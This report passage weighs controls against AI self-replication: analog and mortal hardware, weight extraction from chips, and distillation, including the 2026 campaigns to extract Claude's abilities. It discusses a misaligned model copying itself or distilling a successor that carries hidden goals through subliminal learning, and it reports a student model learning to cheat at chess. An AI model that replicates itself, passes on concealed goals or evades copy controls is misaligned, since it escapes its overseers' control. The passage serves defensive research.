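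*Mortal Computation* (2023) develops the concept as a guide to building machines that resemble living things, and Kleiner uses it to argue that if consciousness is a computation, it is a mortal one. Nobody appears to have turned it into a detailed proposal for preventing self-replication.

A truly mortal model would exist as a single instance without any key service, counter or migration protocol, and it could be moved only by moving the device. But its developer couldn't copy it either. A provider that wanted 10,000 instances would have to teach 10,000 devices separately, and couldn't restore a broken one from a backup. One commenter on a LessWrong post about Hinton's idea struggled to think of a use where an ordinary, copyable model wouldn't be better and eventually cheaper. That is too dismissive of very low-power devices, but it seems right about frontier models.

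### Weights written in and weights learned in place

Hinton's argument applies only to weights that a model learns on the device. In most current work, developers train the model on ordinary digital computers and then write its weights into the array. The array holds an approximate copy of an exact digital file. Anyone with the file can write the weights into as many chips as they like, including replacements for any that are destroyed.

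Each chip would have its own errors, but in simulation, copies of the same weights with different errors performed about equally well. Karfakis and Gupta simulated Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft language model, ten times with different random errors. Its average score on four sets of multiple-choice questions was 78.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The smaller Llama 3.2 1B averaged 42.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

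Developers can also train a model to tolerate errors. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, retrained Phi-3-mini and Llama 3.2 1B to work despite noise and the limited precision of analog inputs and outputs. They adapted the models to typical noise rather than the faults of one chip, so the retrained weights were still an ordinary file. As a by-product, the models could run on low-precision digital hardware. Because this kind of training makes a model more portable, it works against a copying control.

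Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, kept a model's original weights fixed on analog arrays and trained a small adapter to suit both a new task and the hardware's flaws. They tested the method on Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. An adapter trained this way might work poorly on another device, but the much larger base model would still have an exact digital original.

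A fully mortal model would have to learn everything on the device. Engineers have made resistive-memory cells meant for both training and inference, and Karfakis and Gupta base one of their noise models on these cells. Training a frontier model this way is much harder, and Hinton's remark about backpropagation suggests that it may stay unattractive even if it becomes possible.

### How well analog hardware runs real models

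IBM's best-known analog chips use phase-change memory. Heat switches the material in each cell between a disordered state, which conducts poorly, and a crystalline state, which conducts well. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* describes an IBM chip from 2023 with 34 large arrays of these cells. Its designers ran a speech-transcription model with 45 million weights on five of the chips, using more than 140 million cells. The chips had no digital processing cores, so the remaining calculations happened off the chip. The system was 0.9 percentage points less accurate than the software version, according to a comparison in *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026).

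Narayanan and colleagues, from IBM and the memory manufacturer Micron, addressed the problem of size by bonding a logic chip to flash memory with many stacked layers. They trained an image classifier digitally, then wrote each of its 11 million weights into the prototype's memory as one of 16 conductance levels. The prototype holds 24 million weights, at 4.8 million per square millimetre, compared with 66,000 for the 2023 chip. At the prototype's density, a trillion-parameter model would need about 0.2 square metres of silicon, roughly 250 chips the size of Taalas's HC1. The designers expect to improve the density, but nobody has run a model anywhere near that large on analog hardware.

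Most results for language models come from simulations. In March 2026, *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* described earlier analog studies of large models as covering only 1 to 3 billion parameters. Karfakis and Gupta reached 14 billion in November with Microsoft's Phi-4. They also avoided retraining, which had required Büchel and colleagues to process billions of tokens.

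Their method changes how the array represents a layer without changing what the layer computes. If W is the weight matrix and x the input, then

Wx = Rᵀ(RW)x

for any rotation matrix R, because RᵀR leaves a vector unchanged. The array stores RW instead of W, and a digital circuit applies Rᵀ to the output. A suitable R spreads unusually large values across many columns. This helps because the largest weight sets the scale for the whole array, and one outlier squeezes all the other weights into a narrow band of conductances where small errors do more damage. Karfakis and Gupta use a second rotation on the inputs and subtract each input's average value, which the digital circuits can account for separately. Without these changes, Phi-4 scored 27.0% on simulated resistive memory, close to guessing. With them, it scored 72.2%.

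*Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a real cluster of 16 flash-based analog chips for the multiplications that use fixed weights, and digital hardware for everything else. It compared Llama 3 8B, which writes one token at a time, with LLaDA 8B, a diffusion model that fills in a whole passage over many rounds.

| Model and task | Test | Digital score | Analog score |
|---|---|---|---|
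| WideResNet (11 million weights), images in 10 categories | IBM and Micron's flash chip, with some steps in software | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| WideResNet, images in 100 categories | The same chip | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, multiple-choice questions | Simulated phase-change memory, after retraining | 50.2% | 45.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, multiple-choice questions | Simulated phase-change memory, after retraining | 82.1% | 79.7% |
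| Phi-4, multiple-choice questions | Simulated resistive memory, no retraining | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, school maths problems | 16-chip flash cluster with digital support | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| LLaDA 8B, school maths problems | The same cluster | 70.2% | 62.8% |

The maths results are much worse than the others, partly because a long answer gives errors more chances to build up. If noise makes Llama choose a wrong token, Llama predicts the rest of the answer from text that includes the error. A diffusion model such as LLaDA can leave an uncertain word blank until it has filled in more of the passage. Giving LLaDA twice as many rounds to fill in the answer raised its analog score to 71.2%, but took about twice the time and energy.

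Analog weights also change after the chip writes them. Karfakis and Gupta measure the combined effect of writing errors, reading noise and drift in effective bits per weight. In their simulation of an image classifier, phase-change memory fell from 4.62 bits one second after writing to 4.17 bits five days later, and one type of resistive memory fell from 5.67 to 3.91. With their method, image classifiers lost at most 1.7 percentage points of accuracy over those five days, while the unmodified models became useless.

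An operator can correct drift by rewriting the weights, but this requires the original values, so a developer with analog chips has a practical reason to keep the master file accessible. Better materials may make rewriting less frequent. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) presents a new phase-change cell designed for more precise reading. More precise reading also makes a more faithful copy possible, so the improvements that make analog chips useful tend to weaken the claim that nobody can copy their weights.

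### How accurate a copy has to be

An exact copy of an analog array is probably impossible, because the conductances are continuous, every measurement adds noise, and the values drift between measurements. But a copy doesn't need to be exact, because the array itself computes only approximately. IBM and Micron's chip stores each weight as one of 16 levels, or 4 bits, and its multiplications are only as accurate as digital ones with weights of 3 to 4 bits. A copy at that precision would capture nearly everything the chip uses. For a trillion weights, it would take up half a terabyte, half the size of an ordinary 8-bit file.

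Feng and colleagues provide a rough guide to how much error a copy could contain. In their simulations, they replaced each weight θ with θ(1 + σZ), where Z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The cluster's scores in the table correspond to a σ of 0.15, which means that a typical weight is wrong by about 15%. Llama 3 8B's maths score fell by 2% relative to the digital version at a σ of only about 0.03, while LLaDA's fell by that much at 0.09. The errors in a real read-out might follow a different pattern, and a few badly wrong weights could matter more than many slightly wrong ones.

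Whether a degraded copy is good enough depends on its use. A company that stole a model to sell access would be disappointed if the copy scored 51% in maths instead of 75%, but a self-replicating model needs a copy that can keep running and make the next one. In the Palisade experiments, even models that broke into every target often failed to produce a working copy, so a modest loss of ability might stop a chain of copies.

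Errors would also build up if each analog copy were made from the one before. Independent errors grow with the square root of the number of steps, so at 3% per step they would reach about 15% after 25 generations. This would limit replication only if the copies had to remain analog. Once there is an adequate read-out, it can be saved as a digital file, which people or programs can duplicate any number of times without adding error.

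### Copying weights that a device learned for itself

A mortal model is harder to copy because it has learned to rely on the behaviour of its particular chip as well as on its conductances. Suppose one column's converter always reads 5% too high. A network that learned on that chip would have compensated with slightly lower weights, and the same weights on an accurate chip would give answers slightly too low. A complete copy would have to include the behaviour of the original wires and converters, or correct for how the new chip differs.

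Kleiner distinguishes two readings of mortal computation: it is ordinary computation whose details an outside programmer doesn't fully know, or it depends on physical properties that go beyond ordinary computation. If the first reading is right, a mortal model is hard to copy only because nobody has measured the device well enough, and better measurement would make copying easier. The errors that engineers describe in today's analog chips all seem to fit the first reading, since researchers already simulate them on digital computers.

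In *Hinton*, the pseudonymous forum writer the gears to ascension (2023) accepts that a structural copy of such a device would lose small details and wouldn't behave identically, but expects that an imperfect copy followed by distillation would produce a better replica than distillation alone. This prediction is plausible because the copy would start with most of the knowledge in place, but it is untested. Nobody can measure how much of a capable language model's ability would survive the transfer until somebody trains one on analog hardware from the beginning.

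### Published findings on reading analog chips

Several groups have examined whether attackers could extract weights from analog hardware, including chips that use memristors (resistive memory cells). *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) reports published work in which an attacker with physical access and detailed knowledge of the chip could extract individual weights and potentially steal an entire model. Rahman and Burleson (2025), in *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays*, also treat weight extraction as a serious threat. They propose protections built into the array and report that these reduced performance only slightly in initial tests on handwritten digits.

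Side channels have revealed less. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Side-Channel Attack Analysis on In-Memory Computing Architectures*, found that measurements of a chip's power use could reveal the types, order and sizes of a network's layers, without prior knowledge of the network. These details describe the model's architecture, not its weights, but they would help someone rebuild the model. The paper also discusses countermeasures.

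Getting the weights themselves from power measurements seems much harder for large models. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) simulated attacks that recover weights one after another, so an early mistake can spoil later estimates, and the problem gets worse in deeper networks. This limits how much an attacker can rely on a network's tolerance of noise, because a network that tolerates small random errors may not tolerate errors that build on one another. The study isn't specific to analog chips, and it assumes the attacker already knows the architecture and has unrestricted physical access.

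A model trying to copy itself would usually have no laboratory or physical access to its own chip, so it would depend on what the surrounding software could do. Wang and colleagues point out that chip designers can restrict the reading of weight memory. If they did, and the model couldn't reach a digital file of its weights, copying itself from an analog chip would be about as hard as from a hardwired chip, and harder than from an ordinary GPU. Most of that protection would come from blocking reads and keeping the file out of reach. Both are possible with a digital chip, without noise or drift, so analog storage adds much to a copying control only when the model learned its weights on the device.

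## Distillation and behavioral cloning

Keeping the weights inside a chip doesn't stop anyone from recording the model's answers. In distillation, someone collects the outputs of one model (the teacher) and trains a second model (the student) on them, so that the student acquires similar abilities. This is a form of behavioral cloning, or training a model to imitate recorded behavior. The student has its own weights, so it can run without any key or license issued for the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, and Hinton's mortal devices would also have to use distillation to pass on what they learn.

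### Learning from text and learning from probabilities

Suppose the teacher answers a prompt with a series of tokens y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub> and so on. In the simplest kind of distillation, the student trains to minimise

−Σ<sub>n</sub> log p<sub>S</sub>(y<sub>n</sub> | c<sub>n</sub>)

The context c<sub>n</sub> is the prompt plus the part of the answer before y<sub>n</sub>, and p<sub>S</sub> is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher chose. Language models learn from human writing in the same way.

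Before a model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The finished text reveals only the token it picked. A student that also receives the teacher's probabilities, p<sub>T</sub>, can minimise

Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>v</sub> p<sub>T</sub>(v | c<sub>n</sub>) [log p<sub>T</sub>(v | c<sub>n</sub>) − log p<sub>S</sub>(v | c<sub>n</sub>)]

where v runs through the whole vocabulary. This sum is zero only when the two models agree on every probability. If the teacher gives one word 70%, another 20% and a third 10%, a single recorded answer shows one of those words and nothing about the others. The student would need many answers to the same prompt to estimate the 20%, whereas the full probabilities supply it immediately.

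*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared the two approaches by passing a teacher's preference for an animal to a student. Learning from the teacher's probabilities gave more consistent results with less training. In this method, the student wrote the text and learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned at each step. Repeating a few hundred distinct passages produced about 90% of the effect of using 20,000.

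The difference was larger for a skill that was absent from the training text. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen model to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, then trained a student on the teacher's writing about other things. When the student was also given the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. When it was trained on text alone, it learned the format of the answers but explained none of the variation. However, the teacher had learned the skill from 50,000 worked examples in plain text, so text can be enough when it includes examples of the skill.

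### The 2026 disputes over American models

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. The companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, including over 13 million by MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during this activity, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

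The White House made the same accusation in April. Its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, said such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives the scale of five of them.

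| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February total. Anthropic says Alibaba sought Claude's step-by-step reasoning and used it to train three generations of Qwen models. A student model learns more from such reasoning than from the answer alone. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the responses for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI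 campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

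Some of the advisory's details don't fit together. It says DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the models DeepSeek supposedly distilled in that period. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These problems are a reason not to rely on the advisory for the history of any particular model, but they don't undermine the general accusation, which Anthropic's account independently supports.

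*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a November Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, gives more of the Chinese side, based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents. It describes talks in Chengdu in July at which American officials warned that some distillation might amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but they made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models.

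A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The published evidence doesn't settle how much distillation improved these companies' models. The number of exchanges shows only how much effort a company made. Measuring the improvement would require training the same student with and without the teacher's outputs. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but gives no figures. It also has a commercial interest in the dispute and has used the February findings to argue for controls on chip exports. Companies are unlikely to go to this much trouble for something useless, so distillation probably helped a good deal.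 No public evidence yet supports Washington's stronger claim that it was the main cause.

### How close students come to their teachers

According to the Reuters report in AsiaOne, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities, but it can preserve selected skills in a smaller model. Dubiński and colleagues made some of the clearest measurements of the gap between teacher and student models, though under unusual conditions. Their student models started from the same weights as their teachers, which made transfer easier, but trained on data unrelated to the skill, which made it harder.

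| Skill or habit | Before training | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the random network (variation explained) | Almost no valid answers | 38% | 92% |
| Counting letters in a list of words (correct answers) | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Cheating in a chess game (share of games with an attempt) | 10.9% | 58.3% | 100% |

In letter counting and chess, the students closed about half the gap between the original model and the teacher. The letter-counting student was trained only on the text of 11,000 answers the teacher gave to ordinary instructions. A company that distils a skill deliberately would collect examples of the skill itself and should do better.

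Anthropic reports that a model distilled from a frontier model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. It says this happens because general reasoning improves performance on nearly every task.

According to Anthropic, however, safeguards don't transfer to the student. Refusing dangerous requests is part of the teacher's behaviour, but a distiller who collects coding and reasoning examples gets few refusals for the student to imitate. Some of a commercial model's protection also comes from separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs, and distillation doesn't copy those programs.

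### Subliminal learning

A student can also acquire traits that nobody can see in the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard everything except properly formatted numbers and train a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often chooses the cat.

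Cloud and colleagues explained the effect mathematically for models that start from the same weights. In a simplified version of the argument, Δ is the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. For any set of inputs, this changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights first move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's change is

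Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which is never negative. The student's first step therefore can't take it away from the teacher's change and will usually take it closer, whatever the inputs are about. That is how numbers can carry a fondness for cats. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument no longer applies.

Later experiments mostly agree that shared weights matter a great deal, but disagree on whether they are essential. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

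Tang and colleagues ran a larger comparison using small models. They tested whether each student's preference for an animal exceeded that of every comparison student. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of Pythia students passed, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, 14% passed, with a median rise of 2.5 points. Transfer between unrelated models therefore seems real but usually weak, at least through numbers. Ordinary prose carries traits between model families more readily, according to earlier work that both *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* and Tang and colleagues cite.

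Researchers also disagree about how fragile subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a common method that trains a small adapter instead of all the weights. The effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A student model's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but only to 12.9% without a system prompt.

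Tang and colleagues, however, produced subliminal learning while training all of a model's weights. Their model had 160 million parameters and Nief and colleagues' main model had 7 billion, so both results may be right for the models tested. A developer shouldn't count on training all the weights to remove the risk.

Researchers have since tested traits that look more like misalignment than favourite animals do. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with male names. Another student learned from number sequences to cheat at chess. The researchers used these behaviours as stand-ins because scheming and secret loyalties are hard to produce and measure reliably in a laboratory.

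### Whether a distilled successor is a replica

A distilled student doesn't meet the strict definition of self-replication, because its weights differ from its teacher's, and in most of these experiments it was less capable. But switching off the teacher would achieve little if the student had its teacher's goals and enough ability to pursue them.

There is much stronger evidence that distillation passes on abilities than that it passes on goals. Companies distil Claude into models with different weights and architectures, and evidently expect to gain from it. Hidden traits pass most strongly between models with the same starting weights. An outsider distilling a closed model would normally start with another family's public weights, so the student model would probably gain abilities without reliably inheriting hidden goals.

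A misaligned model trying to create a successor would also have trouble giving it the same goals. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop preferences that are similar but not identical to the teacher's, such as a liking for a similar animal. A successor with slightly different goals might not cooperate with the original. The teacher could instead express its goals openly in the training text, which the student could imitate even if the two models had different starting weights, but people checking the data would be more likely to notice.

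Hidden traits are most likely to spread between models from the same developer. The developer has the teacher's full output probabilities and may well distil one model into another with the same starting weights. This could pass on misalignment by accident, even if neither model is trying to replicate. A distilled model is therefore better regarded as closely related to its teacher than as a copy, and it needs its own safety tests even if the teacher passed.

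### What a model acting alone would need

People ran all the campaigns that Anthropic and the US agencies describe. The figures give some idea of how much data the campaigns involved, but they don't show that a model could run one alone.

The amount of data varies enormously. According to the Reuters report in AsiaOne, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. That is far less than Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, but the researchers were only adding to the skills of an already capable model.

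Computing power and time are harder to estimate. Anthropic says that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, but its accounts don't include how many the companies used or how long the training took. A model acting alone would have to obtain those chips and keep control of them until the training finished.

A model trying to replicate itself through distillation might need less help with the engineering. Anthropic found that SenseTime had used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and that Zhipu had used Claude to score and filter training data. So models can already do much of the technical work when people choose the goal and provide the hardware.

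A model that can copy its own weights has little reason to distill itself instead, because copying is faster and preserves all of its abilities. Distillation becomes more attractive as protection of the weights improves.

### Defences and what they cost ordinary users

Limits on outbound data do little against distillation, because the developer is selling the model's answers. If each of Alibaba's exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be about 680 gigabytes of text, compared with perhaps a terabyte for the weights of a trillion-parameter model. All of that text would have left the data centre as normal traffic. Sealed hardware has the same weakness. *AI Security Priorities* lists an interface that resists distillation among the parts of a secure weight module that engineers have yet to design.

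Since perfect protection is impossible, as Cheng and colleagues proved, the realistic aim is to make distillation slower, more expensive or less accurate.

One way to do this is to release less information. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full version but also makes it harder for honest users to find where an answer went wrong. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered full reasoning despite an earlier protection, and that it is strengthening its defences in response. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts also can't edit the earlier parts of a conversation that Claude's reasoning depends on. This blocks a common extraction technique, but some developers will have had legitimate reasons to make such edits.

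The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data becomes less valuable. Their advisory also says that distillers check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures. If a detector wrongly flagged one customer in 1,000, a service with 10 million customers would give 10,000 innocent customers worse answers without telling them. A small error in computer code or medical information could do real harm. Refusing to answer would at least let an innocent customer know there was a problem and complain.

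Developers can also look for suspicious patterns of use. In February, Anthropic said the typical signs were huge volumes of repetitive prompts aimed at a few valuable skills, often from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Forwarded requests from real customers, like those Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly sent, aren't repetitive in that way. Bans are only partly effective. After Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

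Monitoring of this kind requires the developer to analyse every user's activity. Anthropic may ask users to verify their identity if it detects signs of resale or of access from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those who fail. Some legitimate users will lack suitable documents or prefer not to provide them. Anthropic has also tightened checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers often exploited programmes meant for these groups.

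Strong safeguards can at least push distillers to other models. Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, which its staff considered less well protected. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Withholding a model is probably the most effective of these defences, but it also restricts ordinary users the most.

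These customer controls might not stop a model that already works inside its developer's systems, where it may have permission to use other models' outputs. The developer would also need to monitor its own training runs.

*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) proposes a hardware control on the release of information richer than a model's ordinary answers, such as token probabilities and the model's internal calculations. A protected system would withhold this information until it had checked who was asking, where the information would go and how much that person had already received. The running total would have to resist being reset to an earlier value. The proposal is one person's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It has no standing as a standard and expires in March 2027.

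People who use a model's probabilities for legitimate work, such as measuring its certainty, might run into these limits. Most users would notice no difference, because the proposal does not change ordinary answers. Das acknowledges that anyone allowed to collect those answers could still train a model on them.
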